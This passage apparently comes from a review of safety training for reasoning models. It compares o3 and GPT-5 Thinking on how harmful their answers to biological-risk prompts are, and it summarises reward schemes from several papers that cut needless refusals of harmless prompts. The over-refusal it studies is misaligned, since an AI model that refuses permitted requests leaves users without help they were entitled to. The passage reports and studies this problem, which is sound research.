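| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two production models differ in many other ways, and even the controlled pair differed in both supervised examples and reward, so the results are stronger evidence for the whole training method than for multiplication itself.

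The evidence on needless refusals is less direct because Yuan and colleagues mostly infer them from helpfulness scores. The gain on clearly benign prompts was small. The biological set included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and in the controlled comparison, helpfulness on the whole set rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

Other schemes try to reduce these refusals by changing what earns a reward on harmless prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) rewards safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless or ambiguous ones, and multiplies either reward by a yes-or-no format check. Separate rewards gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than one general preference reward, and including ambiguous prompts reduced refusals while maintaining safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses benign prompts that resemble harmful ones and rewards a model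 for recognising them as harmless, answering consistently with that judgement and being useful.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that training models to reason about a user's intent only partly reduces needless refusals. It attributes some of the problem to using one safety reward for both the reasoning and the final answer, which can teach a model to abandon any risky line of thought. Its model, SEAR-1.5B, is rewarded for exploring risky interpretations while it reasons and for reaching a safe final answer, and it refuses less often as a result. A prohibition in the combined rule could likewise apply only to the answer the user sees.
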